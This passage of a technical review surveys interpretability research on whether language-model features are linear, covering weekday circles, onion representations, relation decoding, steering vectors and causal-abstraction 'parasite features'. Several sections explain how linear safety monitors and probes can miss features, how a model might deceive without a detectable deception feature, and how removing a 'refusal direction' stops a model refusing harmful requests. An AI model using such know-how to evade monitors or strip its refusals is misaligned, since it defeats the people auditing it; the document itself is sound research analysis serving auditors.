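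Calling the shape a "circle" also claims more than the evidence usually supports. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that stretching the coordinates of activation space changes lengths and angles but not the number of dimensions a feature occupies. Stretching can turn a circle into an ellipse, but the days still lie in a plane, in calendar order around a convex loop. Even this description is approximate, since Modell and colleagues found that Mistral's days and months also bend through a third dimension, which two-dimensional plots don't show.

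### Onions: storing position in a vector's length

The strongest counterexample violates the scaling rule. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat up to nine random symbols. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time into a single list of numbers. The smallest networks in the study appear to store each symbol as a vector and its position as that vector's size, then add the vectors together. The researchers call this an onion because each position is a layer at a different scale.

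Decimal notation works in a similar way. The number 375 stores three digits in one dimension, and you can extract the 7, but not by multiplying 375 by a constant and adding another. Features in an onion representation still combine by addition, but scaling a symbol's vector doesn't change the symbol's strength. Shrinking the vector moves the symbol to another position in the sequence.

Csordás and colleagues tested three accounts by changing symbols in the stored sequence and checking whether the network then repeated the edited version. The table gives the share of edits that worked:

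| Edit | 64 dimensions | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate subspace for each position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Onion edits also work on the largest networks, which do have separate subspaces, so their success alone does not refute linearity. The case against linearity depends on linear edits failing in the smallest networks. A poor search method could also cause that failure, but the same method found linear subspaces in equally small networks that did not receive their own outputs as inputs.

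None of these recurrent networks was a pretrained language model, and no onion has yet been found in one. They are the only example of an onion in the survey by Lee and colleagues. The survey's other counterexamples include circles and spirals in language models, which the restated hypothesis allows, and a proposal called "centroid affinity", which was tested on GPT-2 Large and does not involve storing position in a vector's length. The larger recurrent networks used linear representations, which is somewhat reassuring. But Csordás and colleagues suggest that the type of representation depends on how much capacity a network has for its task, and language models that rely on superposition are also short of capacity.

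### Refuting each version, and what a monitor could miss

For weekdays in a named model and layer, each version of the claim fails under different results:

| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The day is one direction | Edits in a plane produce every day's answer, and edits along any single direction do not |
| The seven averages lie in six dimensions | None |
| The seven averages lie close to a plane | The best plane captures about a third of their variance, as for random points |
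| The model calculates with a circle in calendar order | Edits based on a shuffled order work equally well |
| Features combine by addition | The step from Monday to Tuesday points a different way in another context |
| Intensity is scaling | Changing only the length of a day's vector changes the day in the answer |

A safety monitor that measures one direction can still detect a chosen day on a circle, because a straight cut can separate any one day from the other six. But it can miss days its designer did not consider. Suppose the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and the monitor measures the direction from Thursday to Monday. Monday scores 0.97 and Thursday −0.97, but Saturday scores exactly 0, the same as text that mentions no day. Deleting this direction would not remove the information about Saturday either, because the other axis of the plane still separates Saturday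 from every other day.

With an onion representation, the monitor would fail even for a value its designer had in mind. A warning sign stored at a small scale would barely change the monitor's reading, while unrelated content stored at a larger scale in the same direction could change it a lot. If the designer lowered the threshold to detect the warning sign, the monitor would mostly flag unrelated content.

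## Facts and relations: from all features to some features

Researchers answered the counterexamples from the Othello board and the days of the week by finding a better description of one feature in each case. Another answer is to claim only that some features are linear, not all. Research on how language models recall facts shows that this claim can be strong or almost empty, depending on whether researchers specify which features they mean.

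### One linear map per relation

The fact that Paris is the capital of France has a subject (France), a relation (capital) and an object (Paris). In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues tested whether one linear map per relation can reproduce how a model gets from subject to object. They collected more than 10,000 facts covering 47 relations and worked mainly with GPT-J, using facts it recalled correctly.

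Let *s* be the activation in a middle layer at the end of the subject's name, and *o* the final-layer activation that determines the first piece of the answer. The layers in between compute *o* = *F*(*s*), where *F* is nonlinear. Close to an example subject *s*<sub>0</sub>, calculus allows a linear approximation:

$$F(s)\approx F(s_0)+J\,(s-s_0)$$

*J* is a matrix of slopes, which record how much each number in *o* changes when each number in *s* changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues averaged this approximation over eight example subjects to get one matrix *W* and one constant *b* for the whole relation, so that *o* ≈ β*Ws* + *b*. They set the multiplier β to 2.25 for GPT-J because the averaged slopes were too shallow.

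The claim rules something out because the map comes from only eight examples. GPT-J's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so some linear map will almost certainly send the dataset's 24 countries to any 24 answers, right or wrong. Fitting a map to all 24 would therefore prove nothing, but a map built from the model's slopes at eight subjects can easily fail on the others.

The researchers tested the map for faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map gives the same answer as the model. To measure causality, they ran the map backwards to calculate how a subject's activation must change to produce a different answer, such as Rome for France, made that change, and counted how often the model gave the new answer. For capitals, faithfulness was 84% to 87%, depending on the wording of the prompt, and causality was 92% to 94%. For the chief executives of companies,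 no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness, although GPT-J could name 69 of them. In 48% of relations, the map matched the model for most subjects.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a similar spread in the newer model OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5% for capitals to 7.5% for people's fathers. They also identified a weakness in the measure, which checks only the first piece of each answer. When they asked the model where 91 people had studied, its answer began with "University" for 54 of them. A map that always produced "University" would therefore score 59% with no information about the person.

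### Predicting which relations are linear

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in the training data. For about two dozen factual relations, they counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the text used to train GPT-J and two OLMo models. A relation's average count correlated with its causality score at 0.82. The correlation was weaker for counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59).

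Causality averaged more than 90% for relations above a threshold of about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. The OLMo thresholds held at every training stage the researchers examined, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Some relations below the thresholds also had good linear maps.

"Some features are linear" is true if capitals are, even though linearity fails for chief executives. The claim that OLMo-7B has a good linear map for every relation averaging more than 1,000 co-occurrences is much easier to refute, because one such relation without a good map would be enough. This claim doesn't cover all features, but it covers every relation in a group that researchers can identify without looking inside the model.

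Merullo and colleagues also used the connection with frequency to make a new prediction. They trained a statistical model to estimate how often a name occurs in the training data from how linear its relations are in OLMo, then applied it to GPT-J on relations not used in training. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a version based on GPT-J's confidence and accuracy, and 31% for always guessing the average. But they do not claim that frequency causes linearity, since they lacked the resources to retrain the models on altered data. For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, the correlation between frequency and linearity was only 0.42.

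Rohweder and colleagues propose that linearity depends on what the model associates with a subject before anyone asks about it. They gave the model prompts such as "France is known for" and used slopes averaged over other countries to convert its activation for France into a ranking of possible next words. They then checked how high the capital ranked. They did the same for 28 relations without using any information about the relation. The ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness, although they chose each map's layer and multiplier using the same subjects they scored.

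The maps for fathers, mothers and chief executives fell furthest below what the ranking predicted, by 26 to 38 percentage points. These relations have hundreds of possible answers, and Hernandez and colleagues had suggested that a model may be unable to encode that many answers linearly in one layer.

A linear map can show an auditor knowledge that a model does not express. Hernandez and colleagues induced GPT-J to make false statements, such as by telling it twice that the capital of England is Oslo. The model then gave the true answer 2% of the time, but their maps recovered it from the activations 54% of the time. The maps are less dependable for rare knowledge. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits based on the linear map succeeded only 44% of the time. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the model's training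 data. Dangerous knowledge may be just as rare, so an auditor should not treat the failure of a linear map as evidence that a model lacks such knowledge.

### Smith's strong and weak versions

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) made the distinction between "all" and "some" explicit by separating two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version is that all features a network uses are linear directions, and the weak version is that some are. Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong version probably false.

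Smith's main argument against the strong version comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can know something without storing it as a separate item. If the chess program AlphaZero prefers one move to another after searching thousands of continuations, the preference results from the whole search, and the reason for it may not be stored anywhere in the program. Stored rules also cannot make up all knowledge. A player who needs a stored rule to move a knight also needs a way to apply it, and if that requires another stored rule, the regress never ends.

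This argument contains no example of a feature that is represented nonlinearly. A defender of the strong version can reply that knowledge without a stored representation is not a feature. But the defender can then no longer infer a complete account of a model's behaviour from a complete list of its features, which is the inference that would matter most to an auditor. As Smith points out, bacteria pursue survival effectively without representing it as a goal, and a model might deceive people without having a feature for deception.

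One reader replied that existing methods cannot distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features humans cannot understand. Another asked what experiment could tell them apart even in principle. Smith proposed finding a mechanism that is clearly useful to the network but does not break down into directions, and he offered the weekday circles as evidence against one-dimensional features. A reader then asked whether a transformer's MLP layers, which apply a nonlinear function to their input, were already such mechanisms. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading, but said the theory of superposition had encouraged researchers to treat anything that directions could not explain as noise.

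In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong would have been a better title". He also retreated on the weak version after some readers questioned the evidence for it. He had meant that researchers can often find examples of linear directions, and he conceded that the version he published was a leap from there. It is safe to claim that more than zero features are linear, but an auditor can't use that claim to predict whether the next feature they look for will be.

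### Lee and colleagues' repair

Lee and colleagues object that no counterexample can refute the weak version. They add that evidence for one feature does not carry over to another, even if both have the same name. For example, one study of "gender" tests the step from "king" to "queen", while another tests whether a model assumes that a nurse is a woman. Researchers nevertheless cite the hypothesis to justify using linear methods on features and layers that nobody has tested. The mathematical arguments for linearity mostly concern the final layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

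Researchers can make a hypothesis about some features testable by specifying the model, layer, feature and dataset. They can then test separately whether a linear function can read the feature and whether the model uses it, since either could be true without the other. For capitals in GPT-J, a researcher could claim that a linear map matches at least 80% of the model's answers and that at least 90% of edits succeed.

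In the Othello networks, a feature could be readable in a layer where editing it had no effect. With facts, editing worked more often than reading. Averaged over all relations, Hernandez and colleagues' maps matched GPT-J's answers 59% of the time, while their edits succeeded 81% of the time, though the researchers had chosen each relation's layer to make the edits work. Under Lee and colleagues' definition, a feature must pass the reading test before they ask whether the model uses it, which excludes relations that researchers can edit but not read.

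The repair makes the hypothesis falsifiable by splitting it into very many small claims, none of which applies to the next model or feature, so an auditor would have to test each one separately. Rules like Merullo and colleagues' frequency threshold are valuable because they are somewhat more general and can still be refuted.

### Four meanings of "linear"

Yao and colleagues argue that even a claim about one feature in one layer is ambiguous, because researchers use "linear" for at least four different claims:

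- **Displacement:** adding a fixed vector to the activation changes the feature, as in the step from "king" to "queen".
- **Readout:** a weighted sum of the activation gives the feature's value.
- **Superposition:** the activation is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the feature's strength.
- **Subspace:** the feature occupies a flat region that may have several dimensions.

Displacements and readouts are easy to confuse because a computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length. Suppose that adding the displacement (1, 1) to the values of two neurons strengthens a feature, and that their sum, a readout with weights (1, 1), measures it. Doubling the first neuron's value and halving the next layer's weights on it leaves the network's output unchanged, but the displacement becomes (2, 1) and the readout becomes (½, 1). The two lists were identical but now point 37 degrees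 apart. Whether they share a direction therefore depends partly on the choice of coordinates.

Yao and colleagues' main example is refusal. Arditi and colleagues (2024) subtracted a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing the vector's direction from the activations stopped the model from refusing harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues reported both results as evidence that a single direction controls refusal. But the vector's length affects only the first intervention. Yao and colleagues accept both experiments but say the combined conclusion is stronger than either one establishes.

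The removal experiment counts against a backup mechanism on the requests tested, but the addition experiment does not. If a model had two separate directions that could each trigger refusal, adding either one would cause refusal, but removing one would leave the other able to trigger it.

### How many features fit in a layer

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that one of these claims can hold without another. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng assume that a layer of *d* neurons stores *m* features in superposition, with at most *k* of them active on any input. They ask how many neurons the layer needs so that the strength of every feature can be recovered to within a fixed error. With nonlinear decoding, about *k* log(*m*/*k*) neurons are enough, a classical result from compressed sensing. With weighted sums, about *k*<sup>2</sup> log *m* neurons are enough, and at least about (*k*<sup>2</sup>/log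 *k*) log(*m*/*k*) are necessary.

For a million features, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants, the formulas give:

| Active features (*k*) | Enough for nonlinear decoding | Necessary for linear decoding | Enough for linear decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,382 |
| 20 | 216 | 1,445 | 5,526 |

These figures show how the requirements grow and are not estimates for a real model. The construction in the proof has its own constant. If strengths range from −1 to 1 and the tolerated error is 0.5, the construction needs about 22,000 neurons for ten active features.

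The square of *k* comes from interference. When a weighted sum reads one feature, each other active feature adds a small error in proportion to its overlap with the weights. In the worst case, these errors all have the same sign, so each overlap must be smaller than about 1/*k* of the tolerated error. Random vectors in *d* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*d*, so making the overlaps *k* times smaller takes *k*<sup>2</sup> times as many dimensions. A nonlinear decoder can avoid much of this increase by searching for the smallest set of features that explains the whole activation. Applying a simple activation function to each weighted sum, as neurons do, does not help much.

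The best vector for reading a feature can also differ from the vector that stores it. Suppose a network stores "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1). The weights (1, −1) give 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so they measure "cat" perfectly. An auditor who used the stored vector (1, 0) as the detector would get 1 for both. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove that the storing and reading vectors for a feature can be almost at right angles.

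A model could therefore store every feature as a direction and still have features that no linear probe can read accurately. This weakens an all-clear based on linear probes even if the auditor is right that the model stores its features linearly.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues (2024) tried to unite the displacement and readout claims. Their argument, as Lee and colleagues describe it, begins at the final layer, where the model scores each possible next word by multiplying its activation *h* by a fixed output vector *u* for that word. It follows that

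$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})}=h\cdot\left(u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}}\right)$$

The difference between the two output vectors is a readout, because it measures how strongly the model prefers "queen" to "king". To steer the model, a researcher needs a displacement that raises this preference without changing unrelated ones, such as the preference for French over English. Converting between the readout and the displacement requires an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Park and colleagues chose an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles. They showed that this "causal inner product" converts the readout into the displacement.

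They tested the rule on Llama 2 7B and found that gender, language and several other concepts were nearly at right angles, as predicted. Golechha and colleagues objected that almost any vectors are nearly perpendicular in so many dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors are typically within about one degree of a right angle. They also showed that whitening, which rescales a space so that the data vary equally in every direction, can make random vectors nearly perpendicular. Since random vectors also pass the test, right angles alone are weak evidence of learned structure.

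Yao and colleagues reply that naming the inner product was still useful, because it turns the dispute into a precise question about which rule supports the claim. Park and colleagues' predictions about interventions rule out more than their prediction about angles. Adding the gender vector has to change the gender of the next word without changing its language, and a random vector is unlikely to change the gender. But their theory applies only to the final layer, so it can't justify steering in the middle layers, where most steering takes place.

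### When steering vectors fail

Steering tests the displacement claim directly, with mixed results. Tan and colleagues (2024) could not steer some behaviours, and even vectors that worked on average had no effect or the opposite effect on some inputs. One of the researchers, replying to Smith, took this as modest evidence that those concepts were not linear.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why some steering vectors fail, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each question, Braun subtracted the activation for the answer that lacks the behaviour from the activation for the answer that shows it, then averaged these differences to get the steering vector. Steering was more reliable when the differences for a behaviour pointed in similar directions and when the vector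 separated the two groups of answers well. Researchers can measure both properties before steering, so they can predict which behaviours a single vector can control and then test the prediction.

Braun concludes that steering fails when a behaviour's representation is too nonlinear for one vector to approximate. The results fit this explanation but do not establish it, because the differences could also scatter if the questions mixed several behaviours under one label, or if the model had no stable representation of the behaviour. Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each behaviour has one true direction, unless the vectors share a component that produces the steering effect.

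Suppose an auditor adds a vector for deception and the model's answers do not change. Before concluding anything, the auditor can check whether the examples used to build the vector agree in direction. If they do not, the vector would probably have had no effect whether or not the model deceives.

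## Unrestricted maps: when any network matches any algorithm

Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm step by step, which is a larger claim than that it contains a feature. The framework uses interventions, so it avoids a weakness of probes, which can read a property that the network never uses. But researchers must also translate activations into the algorithm's variables, and what the claim rules out depends on which translations they allow.

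### Swapping a value between two runs

A standard example is hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. One proposed algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, checks whether the right pair matches, and compares the results. To test whether a network uses it, a researcher takes these steps:

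1. Choose a base input, such as AA BC, and a source input, such as DE FF. In the base, only the left pair matches, so the answer is "no". In the source, the left pair does not match.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but take the value of "left pair matches" from the source. Now neither pair matches, so the answer should change to "yes".
3. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations at one layer. Apply an alignment map, a reversible function that turns each activation into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for "left pair matches".
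4. Copy those numbers from the source's list into the base's list, apply the map in reverse to get an activation, and let the network finish its run from there.
5. Check whether the network answers "yes".

The share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. On this task, guessing scores about 50%.

Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and others introduced in 2023, finds the map by training. The researcher first chooses how many numbers represent each variable, then freezes the network and adjusts the map until swaps produce the predicted answers. The original method allows only rotations of activation space, so a variable can lie along any direction but not along a curve. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on hierarchical equality in which no sets of neurons matched the algorithm's variables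 directly, but a rotation revealed them.

### Two rival algorithms in one small network

A small example shows what can go wrong with more flexible maps. Suppose a network takes two bits and answers 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Its middle layer has four distinct states, one for each input. A "keep-first-bit" algorithm would store the first bit and later compare it with the second. An "answer-first" algorithm would work out the answer immediately, store it and copy it to the output. A reversible map can label the four states to suit either algorithm:

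| Input | State | Network's answer | Keep-first-bit label (first bit, second bit) | Answer-first label (answer, second bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | P | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 01 | Q | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 10 | R | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 11 | S | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Suppose the base is 00, the source is 11, and we swap the first entry of the label. Keep-first-bit predicts an answer of 1, because the first bit is now 1 and the second is still 0. Under its labels, the swap produces (1, 0), which is state R, and the network answers 1. Answer-first predicts 0, because the stored answer now comes from the source. Under its labels, the swap produces (0, 0), which is state P, and the network answers 0. Both algorithms pass for all 16 combinations of base and source, because the swap edits the network differently under each map.

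Restricting the map can distinguish the two algorithms. Suppose the states are the corners of a square, with the first bit along one axis and the second bit along the other. A straight line can divide them by first bit but not by answer, because states with the same answer are at opposite corners, as with "black" in OthelloGPT. If the map must be linear and a straight line must separate each variable's values, only keep-first-bit passes. If the network instead had the answer along one axis and the second bit along the other, only answer-first would pass.

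### The theorem and its proof

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

1. Someone could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
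3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models. They also prove that, if rounding errors are ignored, a transformer with random weights satisfies the second one with probability 1.

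The proof relies on there being more real numbers than entries in any list, even an infinite one. The map can therefore give every activation that occurs a unique value in every coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, and so determines any variable in the algorithm.

A swap combines coordinates from two different inputs. No single input produces that combination, so the map can pair it with any unused activation. The third assumption guarantees that some unused activation leads to the answer the algorithm requires. Pairing each combination with such an activation makes every swap give the predicted answer.

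This map is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. If researchers allow any reversible map, the claim that a network implements an algorithm rules out only algorithms that give different answers or need a larger network. Researchers can check both conditions without looking at the network's activations.

### What trained maps can match

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that proving a map exists does not show that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples, so they trained maps and scored them on new swaps. They compared an identity map, which requires each variable to have its own neurons, with a linear map, which can rotate or reflect the activation space, and a nonlinear map, which is a reversible neural network.

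The hierarchical equality experiment used a three-layer network that solved the task almost perfectly. The identity map generally did worst. The linear map matched the algorithm that checks both pairs much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which a researcher might take as evidence of where the network uses the results of those checks. The nonlinear map removed this difference between layers because it was nearly perfect in all of them. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still scored over 80%.

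Another algorithm copies the first object and then does all the comparisons in one step. It stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which seems to contradict the theorem. The second assumption appeared to hold, since no two of 1.28 million inputs had the same activation. The nonlinear map fitted over 99% of swaps when trained on only 1,000, but no more than 55% when trained on 1.28 million. The map was probably too small to hold the lookup table in the proof.

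Training had also made the copying algorithm harder to match to the network. In the third layer, the smallest distance between activations was about 45 times larger for inputs that disagreed on which pairs matched than for inputs that agreed. In the raw inputs, it was only about 2 times larger. The network had apparently discarded almost all information about the objects' identities once it had computed which pairs matched. Consistent with this, the copying algorithm matched the network somewhat better in the first half of training than in the second. A test that uses a nonlinear map of limited size can therefore still rule out some algorithms, although the theorem doesn't indicate how large the map may be.

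The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on a task called indirect object identification. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text continues "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Of the four model sizes tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm still matched models of all four sizes, and it matched them perfectly when their weights were random. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

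For the largest of these models, the researchers repeated the test throughout training:

| Map | Match with the 410-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear, eight layers | Nearly perfect at every stage, including before training |
| Nonlinear, four layers | Nearly perfect at most stages, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Nonlinear, one or two layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Close to perfect only at the end, roughly following the model's own accuracy |

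The model began to learn the task at about step 3,000, so an eight-layer map could not distinguish a model that had learned it from one that had not. The complexity needed for a good match does distinguish them, because it fell as training proceeded. Researchers could report that complexity instead of a single accuracy figure, much as Voita and Titov did for probes. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take the pattern as support for linear representations, but could not justify this formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the map may also have learned part of the task.

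### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers have debated a similar problem for decades. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock passes through a series of different physical conditions, since its exact condition is always changing. If we label the first, third and fifth conditions A, and the second, fourth and sixth B, the rock has gone through the automaton's sequence.

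David Chalmers replied in 1996 that these labels cover only what the rock happened to do. An object implements an automaton only if it would also have made the right transitions from other states and with other inputs. He added that a realistic computation has states with several components. Each component must correspond to a separate part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the computation requires. A rock is very unlikely to meet these conditions.

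Causal abstraction seems to meet Chalmers's conditions, since swaps test what would have happened and each variable has its own coordinates. But a coordinate is not a part of the network as a neuron is, because its value can depend on every neuron in the layer. With an unrestricted map, researchers can define the coordinates so that any algorithm fits, just as Putnam defined the rock's states. Requiring each variable to have its own neurons would prevent this, but it would also exclude the hierarchical equality network whose variables appeared only after a rotation.

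### Restricting the maps and testing on new cases

Geiger and colleagues respond by defining implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. Under this definition, the claim that a network implements an algorithm is incomplete until the researcher says which maps are allowed.

A circuit for hierarchical equality illustrates the problem. It computes whether the left pair matches and, separately, the final answer, but never whether the right pair matches. A reversible relabelling can nevertheless turn it into the algorithm that checks both pairs. However, changing "left pair matches" in the relabelled version requires holding one component of the original circuit fixed and rewiring another to depend on different inputs. When changing a variable requires such an elaborate operation, it is doubtful that the variable belongs to the circuit.

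One argument for linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily use information that a weighted sum can read. Geiger and colleagues also knew of no pretrained large language model that stores an algorithm's variable nonlinearly, though they consider the question open. Neuroscientists who compare brains with computer models face the same choice, and have criticised linear maps as both too permissive and too restrictive. Geiger and colleagues think the choice should depend on what the explanation is for, and that considering generalisation and prediction is the most useful way to approach it.

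They also caution against always preferring the algorithm that best matches the network. Suppose a network solves hierarchical equality except for one pair of objects, which it wrongly treats as equal. An algorithm with an exception for that pair would match the network perfectly. But the simpler algorithm lets us say that the network misrepresents the pair, and it may predict more about new cases. Adding an exception for every error is like restricting Euler's formula to the solids for which it holds.

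The Pythia experiments support testing on new cases. The nonlinear maps worked on new sentences, but their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained and tested them on separate sets of names. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general variable for word order. Testing on new names can refute the claim that the variable applies to any two names, whereas a test that reuses the training names may not.

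### Linear maps can connect unrelated directions

Restricting maps to linear ones rules out the lookup table used in the proof, but it does not guarantee that the network uses the variable. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can produce a variable, called a parasite feature, by joining two directions that the network never connects. One direction separates inputs by some property, and the other changes the output.

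Their example starts with a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject of the sentence is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before and gender has no effect on the verb. A test of the false algorithm "use a singular verb for men and a plural verb for women" should fail.

To see why it can succeed, consider what happens when a researcher swaps one coordinate of a linear map. The new activation is

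$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big[r\cdot(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}})\big]\,w$$

where *r* is the direction the map reads and *w* is the direction in which the swap moves the activation, scaled so that *r* · *w* = 1. In a rotation, *r* and *w* are the same. Other linear maps allow them to differ, so a swap can read one property and change another.

Suppose the gender neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and a perpendicular direction controls the verb, which is singular below 0 and plural above it. Both subjects are singular, so both have a verb value of −1. The researcher runs the model on "the man" and swaps in the value from "the woman". If a rotation reads along the direction halfway between gender and verb, the swap moves the verb value by half the difference in gender, from −1 to 0, which is not quite enough to make the verb plural. A more general linear map can read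 gender alone and write along both directions. The swap then moves the verb value by the full difference, from −1 to +1, and the verb becomes plural.

Sutter and colleagues prove that such a linear map exists whenever the two directions separate inputs and outputs clearly enough. They prove the same for rotations under stricter conditions. A rotation cannot amplify differences, so the inputs must already be far apart. In the example, a gender neuron with values of −3 and +3 would be enough.

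### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

Sutter and colleagues then looked for parasite features in real models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotated the whole activation, then applied a linear map to two of the resulting coordinates.

They first trained such maps to make the subject's gender control the verb's number. In Pythia-1B, the maps had strong effects across layers, and rotations were less consistent. At the best layer in Qwen2-1.5B, swaps using the map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 on average, compared with 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, a rotation did about as well as the more flexible map, which may mean that rotations can find parasites too.

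This is clearly not a real mechanism, because the unedited model doesn't give women plural verbs. The other experiment tested a mechanism that researchers had seriously proposed. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and it might have a variable for whether to carry a one. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 = 29 into 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, should change the second answer to 81. Rotations could not make such swaps work reliably, but the more flexible maps could.

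The researchers made three checks to see whether the model really used this variable:

- **Position:** They moved activations to points throughout the map's two-dimensional plane. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. When they trained the same kind of map on real agreement between subject and verb, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.
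- **Deletion:** Deleting the plane lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random planes left it at 99.12% on average. The model therefore hardly needs the plane, though models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.
- **False alternatives:** They trained maps to make the carry change the answer by some number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Swaps worked at least 96.6% of the time for every number. No correct method of addition has a carry worth 7, so this success shows that the maps could attach the carry to an arbitrary change in the answer.

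The false alternatives are the strongest evidence because they show that the test would have succeeded even if the proposed algorithm were wrong. The model could still have a carry variable stored in another form.

Testing on new cases does not expose these parasites. In a further experiment, the researchers used the topic of a review to control its sentiment, linking entertainment to "positive" and food to "negative". When they tested the map on nouns and adjectives absent from its training, swaps still made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The false connection generalized because both of the directions it linked were general.

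### The dispute over subspace illusions

Makelov and colleagues had described a related problem, the "interpretability illusion", in 2024. Their example also combines two directions. One separates inputs, but later layers ignore it. The other is dormant: it doesn't vary with ordinary inputs, but it changes the output when a researcher activates it. Intervening along a line between the two can therefore change the output in the expected way through a normally inactive pathway. They considered such an intervention unfaithful because it uses a direction that later layers ignore.

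Wu and colleagues replied that the direction encoding a real variable need not be perpendicular to every direction that later layers ignore. Intervening on the variable can therefore move the activation partly along ignored directions without being misleading. They also argued that the illusions might result from particular evaluation methods, and that the disagreement depended partly on what counts as a cause.

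Sutter and colleagues propose a different criterion: a parasite is unfaithful because it joins two causally unrelated directions. Neither direction has to be dormant or ignored, so Makelov and colleagues' illusions become a special case. This answers Wu and colleagues' objection about ignored directions, but it requires some way to establish that two directions are unrelated. Sutter and colleagues admit that this is difficult to define inside a neural network. They offer two signs, either of which should generally be sufficient: the properties have nothing to do with each other in the training data, or moving along one direction doesn't affect how the other controls the output. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated by the first sign, but a carry and the tens digit are related in arithmetic, so the argument in that case depends on the experimental checks.

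### What an auditor should ask of a reported match

A report that a model implements an algorithm should name the layer, the permitted maps, the number of coordinates for each variable and the inputs used for swaps. Limiting the maps before training gives the claim some content, and each of the following checks could then refute it:

| Check | Result that would count against the match |
|---|---|
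| Train the same kind of map on a copy of the model with random weights | The copy scores about as high |
| Test on names, numbers or topics absent from the map's training | Accuracy falls to about the level of guessing |
| Train maps for deliberately false algorithms | They score about as high as the proposed one |
| Examine where ordinary inputs lie before any swap | They are not in the regions that produce their own outputs |
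| Delete the matched coordinates | The model performs the task almost as well as before |

An auditor needs several of these checks because they detect different errors. Testing on new names exposed the nonlinear maps in the Pythia experiments, but testing on new words did not expose the parasite in the sentiment experiment. Comparing against a copy of the model with random weights helps detect very flexible maps, but that copy may lack the directions that make up a trained model's parasites.

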